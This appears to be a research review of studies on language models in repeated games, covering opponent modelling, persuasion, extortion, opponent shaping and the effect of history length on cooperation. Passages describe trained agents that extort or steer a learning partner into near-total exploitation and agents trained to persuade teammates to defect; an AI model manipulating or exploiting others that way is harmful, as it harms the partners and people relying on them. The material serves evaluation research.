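In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested whether a high score against a new opponent shows that a model has worked out how that opponent thinks. They used hide-and-seek, in which both players choose between the same two actions, and the seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ. The players cannot cooperate in this game, since one player's gain is the other's loss, but because the opponents were programs, the researchers could see the exact probability of each opponent's next move.

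Researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on recorded games against six types of program, training it to answer with the action to choose. One type chose at random with a bias, one learned from its rewards, and one played win-stay-lose-shift. The other three predicted the model's moves with increasing depth. The simplest tracked how often the model chose each action, and the deepest accounted for the model's own attempts to learn about its opponent.

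The model's average result over a 50-round match against the deepest of the six opponents rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Against GPT-5.4, which was not in the training data, the trained model scored +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider, so it won about 52% of rounds as seeker and 35% as hider. Testing only one role would have given the wrong idea of how well the model copes with a new opponent.

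A version trained by reinforcement learning performed even more unevenly. As seeker, it earned 38.3 points against win-stay-lose-shift, which is easy to predict, but only 1.0 against the deepest program and −8.6 against GPT-5.4. The three scores average about 10 points, which is positive only because of the score against win-stay-lose-shift.

Xie and colleagues then measured prediction separately, by averaging the squared difference between the model's forecast of the opponent's next move and the true probability. For a version trained to write out its view of the opponent before choosing, fine-tuning reduced this error from 0.168 to 0.131. The model also played better than before, but its forecasts were still less accurate than answering "50%" every time, which would have given an error of 0.052.

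The best action depends only on which of the opponent's moves is more likely, so forecasts of 51% and 99% for the same move lead to the same choice. A simple habit can also lead to that choice without any forecast.

Training directly on the probabilities worked much better, but mostly when the prompt named the opponent's type and settings. On new matches, the error was 0.012 with this information and 0.052 without it. When half the training examples omitted the information, the error on prompts without it was about a third lower than after equally long training that always included it. GPT-5.4 had a similar difficulty. It chose the best action 67% of the time, which rose to 96% when the researchers told it what the opponent expected it to do.

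Tit-for-tat uses only the other player's last move, so a model can reciprocate well with a new partner without understanding that partner, and poor forecasts don't prove that it fails to reciprocate. Forecasts matter more against opponents that switch strategies or exploit cooperation, because their last move can be a bad guide to their next one. To test whether a model understands its partner, an experimenter has to ask it to predict the partner's moves as well as choose its own.

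### Persuading teammates to cooperate

New players can also be teammates, which gives a trained model another way to raise cooperation, by persuading them. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied the Red-Black Game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Before each round, the members of each team argue in turn and then choose black (cooperate) or red (defect) by majority vote. Both teams gain 3 points if both choose black and lose 3 if both choose red. If only one chooses red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three in round five, by five in round eight and by ten in round ten.

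The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on arguments for cooperation written by Kimi-K2, a larger model. They placed one trained agent in a team with four unmodified models and tested the team on three scenarios absent from the training data, including a trade war. The table gives the average share of rounds in which the team chose to cooperate.

| Teammates | No trained agent | One trained agent |
|---|---|---|
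| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 62% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 41% | 66% |

Part of each increase comes from the trained agent's own vote. If the five LLaMA agents voted independently, replacing one of them with an agent that always votes to cooperate would raise the team's cooperation rate from 65% to about 80%. This is only a rough estimate, because the agents argue with each other before voting and so don't vote independently.

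Hsing and colleagues ran a better check, the mute test, with Qwen teammates. When the trained agent could only announce its vote, cooperation was 38%, compared with 62% when it could argue. The researchers also trained agents to argue for defection, and one of them reduced cooperation in a LLaMA team from 62% to 13%. Both results suggest that the trained agents affect cooperation by persuading their teammates.

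The results are not evidence of reciprocity, which the researchers deliberately kept out of the training data. They asked Kimi-K2 for cooperation even after exploitation and filtered out examples that argued for retaliation. To generate the data, they used nine scripted opponents, including tit-for-tat, constant defection, and several that cooperated at first and then defected for a few rounds. Although these scripts would make a good test set for reciprocity, the training rewarded cooperation against all of them.

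It is also unclear which opponent the teams faced in the main experiments. According to an appendix, the opposing team always defects. If so, a reciprocating team would defect in nearly every round, and 92% cooperation would mean that the team let itself be exploited. A team that always cooperates with such an opponent loses 150 points over the game, twice as many as a team that always defects. But according to the main text, the two teams' joint score became zero or negative in the mute test, which suggests that it was otherwise positive. The joint score can never be positive against a team that always defects. Separate cooperation rates against a cooperating and a defecting team would have shown whether the trained agent's team reciprocates.

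The exploiter-prompt test used Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a grid, gather sugar and spice, and trade with neighbours. An agent dies if it runs out of either. After agreeing on a trade, each agent can keep its promise or break it. Hsing and colleagues gave every agent a prompt that told it to accumulate as much as possible and described trust as a liability and naive people as opportunities. One population consisted of copies of the trained model and the other of copies of the original Qwen3-14B.

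The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the original model. Among agents that died of old age or starvation, 85% of the trained agents died of old age, compared with 13% of those running the original model. The training therefore still had an effect under a selfish prompt.

But the exploiter in this test is a set of instructions, and every agent in a population had the same instructions and parameters. The trained agents met only copies of themselves, so, as is usual with self-play, the test doesn't show how they would act with different partners. Selfishness and trade also don't clearly conflict in this test, because an agent that needs both sugar and spice gains from trading whether or not it cares about its partner. To find out whether the trained model can protect itself, the researchers would have had to place it among agents that break their promises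 and measure whether it stops trading with them.

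## How the choice of training opponents affects what is learned

The experiments so far mostly varied the test and kept the training the same. But a model's training opponents determine which rules earn the most reward, so changing the opponents can change the rule the model learns.

### Why one opponent teaches so little

The table gives the expected total points of four strategies against three opponents, using payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and a 90% chance of another round. The "test once" strategy defects in round one. If its opponent also defects in that round, it defects from then on. Otherwise, it cooperates in round two. If the opponent punishes the first defection in round two, the strategy keeps cooperating. If the opponent doesn't, the strategy defects from then on.

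| Strategy | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Always cooperate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Always defect | 13 | 10 | 40 | 21 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23 |
| Test once | 28.3 | 10 | 39.1 | 25.8 |

A model that trains only against tit-for-tat can earn the full 30 points by always cooperating. It doesn't need to use the history of play, so the reward can't favour reciprocity over always cooperating. Training only against a constant defector has the same problem, except that the model does best by always defecting.

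If half the opponents play tit-for-tat and half always defect, the best strategy that ignores the history is to always cooperate, which averages 15 points. Tit-for-tat averages 19.5, so the model now gains from reading the history.

A varied pool can favour exploitation over reciprocity, however. With all three opponents in the pool, "test once" outscores tit-for-tat because it finds the opponents who never retaliate and exploits them. A varied pool rewards a model for identifying its opponent, but what the model then does depends on which opponents are in the pool.

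### From random opponents to extortion to cooperation

Agents that learn independently in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. One early remedy was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a 2018 algorithm that accounts for how an agent's moves will change what its opponent learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that LOLA's designers were surprised when LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat. Advantage Alignment, the method Piche and colleagues adapted for language models, follows the same general idea.

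Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether a varied pool of opponents could replace this special machinery. Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. They created each random opponent by drawing its probability of cooperating in round one and each of the four probabilities in its response profile uniformly between 0 and 1.

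Most randomly generated opponents are not worth cooperating with. Cooperating always loses the agent 1 point and gives the other player 2. Against an opponent that responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating therefore improves the agent's score only if it raises the opponent's chance of cooperating next time by more than 50 percentage points. If the opponent's probabilities of cooperating after each of the agent's two moves are drawn at random, this happens one time in eight. The actual random opponents also respond to their own last move, so this figure is a rough estimate.

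The researchers broke the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent against random opponents only. When they tested it against particular fixed strategies, it found the best response to each one during the game. Its parameters didn't change during play, so it must have adapted by using the history.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which means making cooperation worthwhile for a partner while keeping the larger share of the gains.
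3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training.

Extortion works because the partner adapts. Suppose an extorter cooperates 70% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates averages 0.4 points per round, while the extorter averages 1.3. A partner that always defects will soon earn nothing, so a partner that adapts to earn more points will cooperate, even though the extorter earns more.

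Two trained extorters can end up cooperating because they still respond to each other. Each pressures the other to cooperate more, and the parameter updates reinforce the change. If both instead followed the 70% rule rigidly, they would eventually both defect in the same round and then never cooperate again.

In the full experiment, Weis and colleagues combined these steps. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against random opponents, with nothing to identify which kind it was facing. Across ten random seeds, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Partway through training, they still tried to extort each other at the start of a game but cooperated more as it went on. The agents mostly defected against random opponents that didn't behave like tit-for-tat.

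These agents learned to cooperate with partners that respond to their cooperation. The results give no reason to expect them to cooperate with a partner that always cooperates, whatever they do, and such a partner would be a useful held-out test.

The researchers used two training methods. Advantage actor-critic is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Predictive policy improvement trains a network to predict how the game will continue and simulates the next 15 rounds before each move. Both methods produced cooperation in the mixed pool. But when two extorters trained only against each other, some of the actor-critic pairs cooperated at first and then fell back into mutual defection.

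### Removing the random opponents or revealing who they are

Weis and colleagues also ran two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient to see whether the result depends on it. In one, they removed the random opponents, so each agent trained only against another learning agent. In the other, they kept the mixed pool but told each agent whom it faced, by giving it either a random opponent's exact probabilities or a marker for a learning agent. Both ablations ended in mutual defection.

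The ablation without random opponents is slightly confounded for predictive policy improvement, because the researchers also pretrained the network on sequences of random moves instead of the original games. The actor-critic agents also ended up defecting, and the only change for them was the pool of opponents.

The other ablation is more informative because the agents still met a wide variety of opponents. An agent that knows it faces another learner can adopt a fixed rule for that case, such as always defecting. It no longer has to judge the other learner by its moves, so that learner has less opportunity to influence it. The researchers conclude that cooperation depended on agents having to infer from past moves what kind of opponent they faced.

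### What carries over to language models

The agents were small recurrent networks with far fewer than a million parameters. Such networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a summary, which here was 128 numbers. The agents learned the game from scratch and without written instructions, so they couldn't have prior associations with words such as "defect" or a prior preference for one action label.

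Weis and colleagues argue that their method should suit large language models, which already adapt to the text in their prompts. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't test it. A language model starts with existing habits, and training against a mixed pool of opponents wouldn't remove them if every training prompt used the same labels and layout.

The prompt also has to contain enough history for the model to identify its opponent, which means more than the single round that Tennant and colleagues included. But the prompt shouldn't identify the opponent for the model. Even a phrase such as "your opponent follows a fixed policy" reveals part of what the model is supposed to infer.

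Some evidence from language models suggests that withholding the opponent's type during training helps. In the hide-and-seek study by Xie and colleagues, omitting it from half the training examples lowered the overall forecasting error. Forecasts improved for the two more sophisticated kinds of predicting opponent but worsened for the simplest kind. The model had trained on all of these opponents, so these results do not show whether the omission helps with unfamiliar ones.

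### Steering a partner that is still learning

In the extortion step, the exploited agent had fixed parameters and adapted only during the game. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied a partner whose parameters were changing too. They used the same two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and prisoner's dilemma payoffs as the fine-tuning study by Tennant and colleagues, which Hailes and Musolesi also worked on.

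The baseline was two ordinary learners, each training to maximise its own points. The prompt described the game and gave both players' last moves. After every game of 20 rounds, both learners updated their parameters. They ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each per round.

The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper", trained with their method, ShapeLLM. The shaper plays five games in a row against the same partner. The partner updates its parameters after each game, but the shaper updates only after all five, to maximise its total points over the series. It can therefore learn to give up points in one game if this changes the partner's behaviour in the next. Its prompt includes a running count of how often each combination of moves has occurred in the series.

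The table gives average points per round after training. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs unchanged.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
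| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply and stayed at a level that kept its partner cooperating. Later it slowly reduced its cooperation until it was taking almost everything. In Stag Hunt, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, which is safer but pays less. With a shaper, both players learned to hunt stags.

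The same method therefore led to exploitation or cooperation depending on the shaper's payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper for the players' joint points. Under that reward, the stable outcome is that the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. A partner that is still learning can learn to exploit unconditional cooperation, which the joint-points reward also favoured in Tennant and colleagues' study.

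The extra information in the prompt doesn't explain the shaper's success in the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers gave an ordinary learner the running counts for the current game, both players still ended in mutual defection. In Chicken, the counts seemed to help at first, with the learner that had them averaging 2.60 points to its opponent's 1.38. But after the researchers changed the opponent's action labels from S and G to N and M, that learner got the worse outcome every time. Changing the labels had changed how often the opponent swerved at the start, which determined who won.

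They also varied the partner's starting behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma by changing the letters used as action labels. The untrained partner cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, depending on the letters. The shaper earned at least 3.95 points per round against all three, and the partner that started out most cooperative ended up with the fewest points. Label preferences can therefore affect training as well as test results.

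### Cooperation that continues to change after release

If developers keep training a model on its interactions after release, its partners can influence what it learns. A test of the released version then measures only how the model behaved before this further training. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that opponents might be able to exploit continually learning models without access to their parameters.

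A rising cooperation rate would not be reassuring, because it could mean that a model is being exploited. The shaper in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma averaged 3.86 points more per round than its partner. Scores differ only when one player cooperates alone, and then by 4 points, so the partner must have cooperated alone in at least 96% of rounds. The partner's cooperation rate would make it look like an excellent cooperator, although it was failing to respond to near-constant defection.

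Further learning should in principle have corrected this, because defecting would have earned the partner about 1 point per round instead of 0.1. It possibly didn't because reinforcement learning can only reinforce moves the model tries, and a model that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defecting. The final scores come from games played after training ended, so we don't know whether the partner would eventually have recovered.

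Developers could test for this weakness before release by letting a copy of the model keep learning against a shaper and measuring its response profile after each update. This test would be harder than the one by Piche and colleagues, who trained exploiters against agents with frozen parameters. A fall in p_CC − p_CD would show that the model was retaliating less, even if it was cooperating more overall.

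Stopping all training at release would prevent this kind of change, but not exploitation within a game. Opponents could extort Weis and colleagues' frozen agent because it adapted to them.

It is also unknown whether two language models trained as shapers would push each other towards cooperation, as the small networks did. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired shapers only with ordinary learners. They restricted each move to a single letter, so neither player could make promises or threats.

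### How much memory the reward requires

A model that trains with varied partners may still use only a small part of the history of play. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) shows how to calculate how much reward a player with limited memory can earn. The study isn't about cooperation, but the method also applies to repeated games.

Each task contains a hidden machine with a few states. One machine, for example, tracks the remainder when a growing binary number is divided by seven. The agent sees every symbol that enters the machine and chooses some of them, while the environment chooses the rest at random. The agent earns a reward only if the machine finishes in an accepting state.

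Because the experimenter knows the machine, a program can calculate the highest average reward any agent could earn. It can also calculate the highest average reward for an agent that remembers only the last few symbols, which Allchin calls a finite-memory ceiling. The table gives these ceilings for the remainder-by-seven task with eight symbols, where the agent chooses 80% of the symbols on average.

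| What the agent remembers | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random play) | 18% |
| Last symbol | 71% |
| Last two symbols | 76% |
| Last four symbols | 96% |
| All symbols | 100% |

An agent can earn 70% of the best possible reward by remembering just one symbol, so that score doesn't show that it has partly learned to track the remainder. A reward rules out a given short memory only if it stays above the most that an agent with that memory could earn.

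Most of the experiments used small recurrent networks. Allchin trained a simple classifier to read the machine's state from each network's internal activity, and found that reward did not reliably indicate whether the network had tracked the state. Among the networks with disappointing rewards, some contained almost no information about the state that the classifier could read, while others contained plenty but did not use it.

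In a preliminary extension, he trained Qwen 2.5 models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. With proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm Tennant and colleagues used, a model improved at a workflow task that didn't require counting, but in the remainder-by-five task with eight symbols, the reward did not rise steadily in any of three runs.

The remainder-by-seven task gave less stable results. All six runs spent time between 47% and 68% of the best possible reward, below the maximum achievable by remembering one symbol. Five then climbed to about 95% or more, but none stayed there. Four of these collapsed to below the level of random play, and the other returned to its earlier level. Testing only the best saved version would have missed this instability. In two collapsed versions that Allchin examined, the classifier could still identify the remainder with well above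 chance accuracy, so the models had kept the information but stopped using it properly.

### Repeated games in which one round is enough

All five strategies in the table of named strategies near the start choose their next move from the previous round alone. If the chance of another round stays constant, a player that also remembers only one round can earn the maximum against any of them, because earlier rounds have no further effect on what the opponent will do. A perfect score against one of these opponents therefore can't show that a model uses a longer history.

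Training against a mix of two types of opponent may not reward a longer memory. In a pool with equal numbers of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, no strategy that remembers more than the opponent's last move does better than tit-for-tat, because that move is enough to choose the right reply.

Adding players who always cooperate makes a longer memory useful, because "test once" depends on how its partner responded to the initial defection. After a round of mutual cooperation, it must defect in round three against a constant cooperator but cooperate in round four against tit-for-tat. A prompt that contains only the last round is the same in both cases, unless it also gives the round number.

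In that example, the longer memory helps the player exploit cooperators. Researchers who want memory to support cooperation need different opponents, such as a mix of tit-for-tat players that occasionally defect by mistake and players that defect most of the time. A single defection could then come from either type, and the earlier rounds would help the model decide whether to forgive it. Before training, the researchers could calculate the highest score possible with a one-round memory, then check that the trained model scores higher.

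Allchin's results suggest that a language model may struggle to learn this from reward alone. But noticing that a partner usually defects is easier than tracking a remainder, and a model that can write out its reasoning could count the defections before answering.

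## Real and fabricated interaction histories

Giving a model a longer record of past rounds helps only if the model responds to it sensibly. An experimenter can measure this response with a real history, which the model produced by playing, or a fabricated one. Each kind can provide evidence that the other doesn't.

### What real play leaves out

Real play can't measure p_DC and p_DD for a model that never defects, and it provides little data on them for a model that rarely does. A model that defects in 1% of rounds has to play about 5,000 rounds to produce 50 moves that follow its own defections. Those moves may also be atypical, because a model that defects mainly after a long run of hostility from its partner may be responding to the whole run and not just the last round.

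Histories with frequent defections can have gaps too, if the two players' moves are perfectly correlated. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports ten-round games in which four small open models, none fine-tuned for cooperation, played copies of themselves. In one game, Harmony, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Yet when the players couldn't exchange messages, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B changed their move every round in 591 of 600 Harmony games. In 434 of these games, the copies alternated between both cooperating and both defecting, so there was never a round in which only one of them defected.

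In-step games contain only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so a player's moves in them fit two rules equally well: the player switches from its own last move, or it does the opposite of the other player's last move. The 157 out-of-step games support the first rule, because a player following the second would have repeated its own last move in those games.

### What fabricated records leave out

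Fabricated records can cover every outcome while keeping the layout and number of rounds fixed, but the model may see a past it would never have produced. If a model that always cooperates reads that it has defected eight times in a row, it may just continue the pattern in the text, in which case its answer would be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary games.

In a scripted history, the other player also can't respond to the model's next move. One answer can show that a model retaliates, but not whether the two players ever return to cooperating. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated after every invented round in Pal and colleagues' study except those in which only the other player had defected. If two copies follow this rule and one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round while the first returns to cooperating. They then swap roles every round and never again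 cooperate at the same time. This prediction assumes that only the last round matters, and real play would be needed to check it.

### A paired test

An experimenter can combine the two kinds of history by taking a record from a real game, asking the model for its next move, then changing one thing in the record and asking again.

Suppose the record has five rounds, in which the model always cooperated and the other player defected only in the last. The table gives the next move under five rules. "Follow the majority" means cooperating if the other player cooperated in most of the visible rounds.

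| Record shown | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Follow the majority | Repeat own last move | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | D | D | C | C | C |
| Other player's last move changed to C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Other player's first three moves changed to D | D | D | D | C | C |
| Model's own last move changed to D | D | D | C | D | C |
| Rounds in reverse order | C | D | C | C | C |

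Each rule gives a different column. Real models will follow such rules only loosely, so the experimenter would repeat the test on many records and average the changes in the probability of cooperating.

The unchanged record is also a control. If the model chooses different moves when shown this record than it did in the original game, something else about live play is affecting its original moves, such as its own earlier reasoning in the conversation. After each edit, the experimenter has to recalculate the points and any summary statistics to keep the record consistent.

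Most edits can still create an unlikely history. For instance, a tit-for-tat player would have defected in round two of the reversed record. Changing the other player's last move is the safest edit because the model hasn't yet responded to it.

### Longer histories and less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of visible past rounds affects cooperation in real play. Seven open models, none fine-tuned for cooperation, played copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. The prompt put the chance of another round at 99% and instructed the model to maximise its long-run points and reason briefly before each move.

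The researchers used four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma.
- A public goods game, in which three players each keep one point or put it in a pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and shares it equally.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Equal claims are paid in full. Otherwise both players get the lower claim, plus 2 points for the lower claimant and minus 2 for the higher. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperating.
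- A Trust Game with two moves, in which the payoffs depend on the player's role.

Cooperation was below 50% in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and game when no history was visible. Seeing two rounds usually raised cooperation a lot, but in 18 of the 28 combinations it then fell as the history grew to 80 rounds. Liu and colleagues call this decline the "memory curse".

The falls in cooperation ranged from 3 percentage points for Mistral-7B to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B, both in the Trust Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell in only two of the seven models, and the other five almost always cooperated once any history was visible. GPT-OSS-20B had the larger fall, from 92.1% with two visible rounds to 36.2% with five and 20.6% with 80.

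One possible reason is that a defection stays in a two-round record for only two rounds, but in an 80-round record for 80. Each retaliation then adds another defection. But these games can't separate the effect of the record's length from the effect of its contents, because players who defect more also produce worse records.

A public goods game that mixed players with different memory lengths comes closer to isolating the effect of length. One player saw two rounds of history and the other two saw 80. With GPT-OSS-20B, the short-memory player cooperated 37.7% of the time and the others 5.0%. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral-7B, 5 for Gemma-3-12B, and almost zero for the two Llama models.

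Liu and colleagues tested the models without written reasoning and concluded that reasoning makes the problem worse. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations and lower in four. In the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time with reasoning and 100% without it. But a high cooperation rate without reasoning isn't necessarily a sign of forgiveness, because a model that gives the same answer whatever the record contains would also be unaffected by a bad history.

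Some of the results without reasoning look wrong. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 0% of the time with two visible rounds, 79.2% with three and 0% with five. With reasoning and three visible rounds, it cooperated 71.0% of the time. Several other models show similar jumps at three rounds, so the researchers may have run that batch with the reasoning prompt by mistake. The comparison at 80 rounds doesn't depend on that batch.

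### Replacing the past with invented cooperation

To separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of its contents, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. They ran this test in the Trust Game on five of the seven models. In the strongest version, 78 rounds were invented and only the latest two were real. The last column of the table comes from the main experiment, where the prompt contained only two rounds, both real.

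| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

The invented past restored most of the cooperation in three models, some of it in GPT-OSS-20B and little in Mistral-7B. Length alone therefore can't explain the low rates with 80 real rounds. As the last column shows, replacing the older rounds with invented cooperation raised cooperation more than removing them did in every model, a difference that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. The invented rounds must therefore hide past defections and also give the models a reason to cooperate or a pattern to follow.

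The effect faded as the share of real rounds grew. Llama-4-Scout-17B still cooperated 70.8% of the time with 10 real rounds, but only 11.6% of the time with 40.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, the researchers also tested a fabricated history that mixed the lowest and highest claims in roughly the same proportions as real play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after an entirely cooperative history but 3.1% after a mixed one. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 52.4% and 28.8%. The other three models cooperated at least 94% of the time after either history.

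In this design the latest rounds are live, so the players can respond to each other, which they can't do in a fully scripted record. But every invented round in the Trust Game showed both players cooperating, which would make a model cooperate more whether it reciprocates or repeats its own past moves. To tell these apart, the researchers could have tested one history of 78 invented rounds in which only the other player cooperated, and another in which only the model did.

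The Trust Game's payoffs add another explanation. In one of the two roles, a player whose partner cooperates earns 10 points by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns nothing by cooperating and 4 points by defecting. That player therefore does best in a single round by matching the move it expects from its partner. A fabricated history of cooperation could make it cooperate more just by leading it to expect cooperation.

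### Training on reasoning about the future

The researchers then looked for a cause in the models' written reasoning. They counted terms from two lists, one about the future and mutual benefit ("long-term", "reputation") and one about risk and past patterns ("betray", "consistently"). With 80 visible rounds, terms from the first list made up 50% of the matches in the combinations where cooperation held up, and 34% in the others. This is weak evidence of a cause, since a model that has decided to cooperate will tend to write about mutual benefit anyway.

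A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether cooperation changes. Liu and colleagues collected reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game. They kept examples that focused on the future, made sense and referred to the specific history, regardless of the move that followed. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 of these examples using LoRA. The table gives Mistral-7B's cooperation rate against copies of itself with 80 visible rounds.

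| Game | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (training game) | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% | 14.7 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100.0% | 65.2 |

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general way of reasoning and not just an action label. The Traveler's Dilemma supports the conclusion that it did not just learn a label. A0 was the cooperative label in the training game, but there it is the lowest claim and A3 is the cooperative one, so a model that had only learned to answer A0 would have cooperated less.

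Results from the other two new games can't rule out a habit of choosing a particular label. A0 is the cooperative label in the Trust Game and, according to the appendix, in the prisoner's dilemma too, although the main text describes the prisoner's dilemma labels as "Option A/B". The gain in the Traveler's Dilemma was also unstable. At some shorter history lengths, between an eighth and a quarter of the runs collapsed into undercutting.

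It's less clear that the model learned to reason about the future, because 98% of the texts the researchers selected for this style ended in cooperation. If the training examples had the same proportion, about 1,716 of them ended in cooperation and 35 in defection. The model may have learned only to cooperate and to write the kind of reasoning that comes before cooperating. The researchers acknowledge that their selection makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

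A control could separate the two explanations by training two copies of the model. One would train on cooperative moves accompanied by reasoning that doesn't look ahead, and the other on forward-looking reasoning that leads to defection as often as to cooperation. Thinking ahead can lead to defection when, for example, a partner will never reciprocate, because the player then has no reason to keep cooperating.

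The near-100% cooperation also isn't evidence of reciprocity, because it comes from self-play, and the trained model didn't play against a defecting opponent in either the main experiments or the appendix. The results also don't show that the model can forgive, because both copies cooperated almost all the time and the 80 rounds they saw contained hardly any defections.

The researchers didn't run the invented-history test on the trained model, but a reversed version could show whether the model reciprocates. The prompt would contain 78 rounds in which the model cooperated and the other player defected. The existing games may also contain some evidence. In the Trust Game with two visible rounds, the trained model defected in about 8% of its moves, so the researchers could check how its copy responded to those defections.

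### How general training changes the response to history

Most models go through a lot of general fine-tuning before anyone trains them on a game. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested whether this general fine-tuning changes how a model responds to history. It compared 21 checkpoints (saved versions) from seven model lineages. Each lineage had a base version trained to continue text, a supervised version fine-tuned on example answers, and an "aligned" version trained further with preferences or rewards.

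Copies of each checkpoint played seven games for 200 rounds, with the visible history limited to either the last two rounds or the last 40. The table gives the average change in cooperation when this limit rose from two rounds to 40, in the six games where each choice is either cooperative or not.

| Version | Change (points) | Lineages in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 | 2 of 7 |
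| Supervised | −8.1 | 7 of 7 |
| Aligned | −10.9 | 7 of 7 |

Most of the increase in sensitivity had appeared by the supervised stage, where cooperation fell by 6.9 points more than in the base versions. The comparison covers only seven lineages, so the 95% interval for this difference is wide, from about 0.2 to 13.7 points. The further increase of 2.8 points from the supervised to the aligned versions could be due to chance.

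The stability of the base versions may reflect near-random choice rather than a strength. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, their average cooperation rate stayed between 52.9% and 54.3%, close to what coin tosses would give, even as the benefit of cooperating fell by more than half. General training may therefore have made the models more sensitive to history partly by making them respond to the game at all. This can't be the whole explanation, because two base versions did respond to longer histories, with cooperation falling by 7.6 and 6.0 points.

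Comparing released checkpoints also can't identify which part of the training mattered, because the lineages differ in both their training examples and their alignment methods. Isolating one part would require training copies of the same model with and without it. Self-play creates a further problem because replacing a checkpoint also replaces its partners, which changes the interaction history the new checkpoint receives.

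Liu and colleagues dealt with the second problem by giving supervised and aligned versions of the model the same saved records from public goods games. They either showed or hid the record, and told the model either that this was the last round or that another round was 99% likely.

| Instruction | Version | Contributed, record hidden | Contributed, record shown | Effect of record (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
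| Another round likely | Supervised | 58.2% | 41.9% | −16.3 |
| Another round likely | Aligned | 63.4% | 41.4% | −22.0 |
| Last round | Supervised | 51.5% | 35.8% | −15.7 |
| Last round | Aligned | 46.6% | 34.6% | −12.0 |

In the last round, contributing always lowers the player's score, whatever happened before, so a player that cared only about points should ignore the record. The models contributed less on average when they saw the record, which suggests that they respond to past behaviour even when doing so can't affect later rounds. However, the effect varied greatly between lineages, and hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

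A separate test used scripted records with seven patterns. In one, everyone cooperated; in another, only the tested model did; in a third, only its partners did; and in a fourth, nobody did. These four match the outcomes in a response profile, so the models' answers could be used to calculate reciprocity and persistence. Another pattern had 20 rounds in which nobody cooperated, followed by 20 in which everyone did. Comparing it with 40 rounds of full cooperation would show whether the models cooperate less because of their partners' old defections. However, the main results average over all the patterns, so they show only how the instructions about future rounds changed the models' choices.

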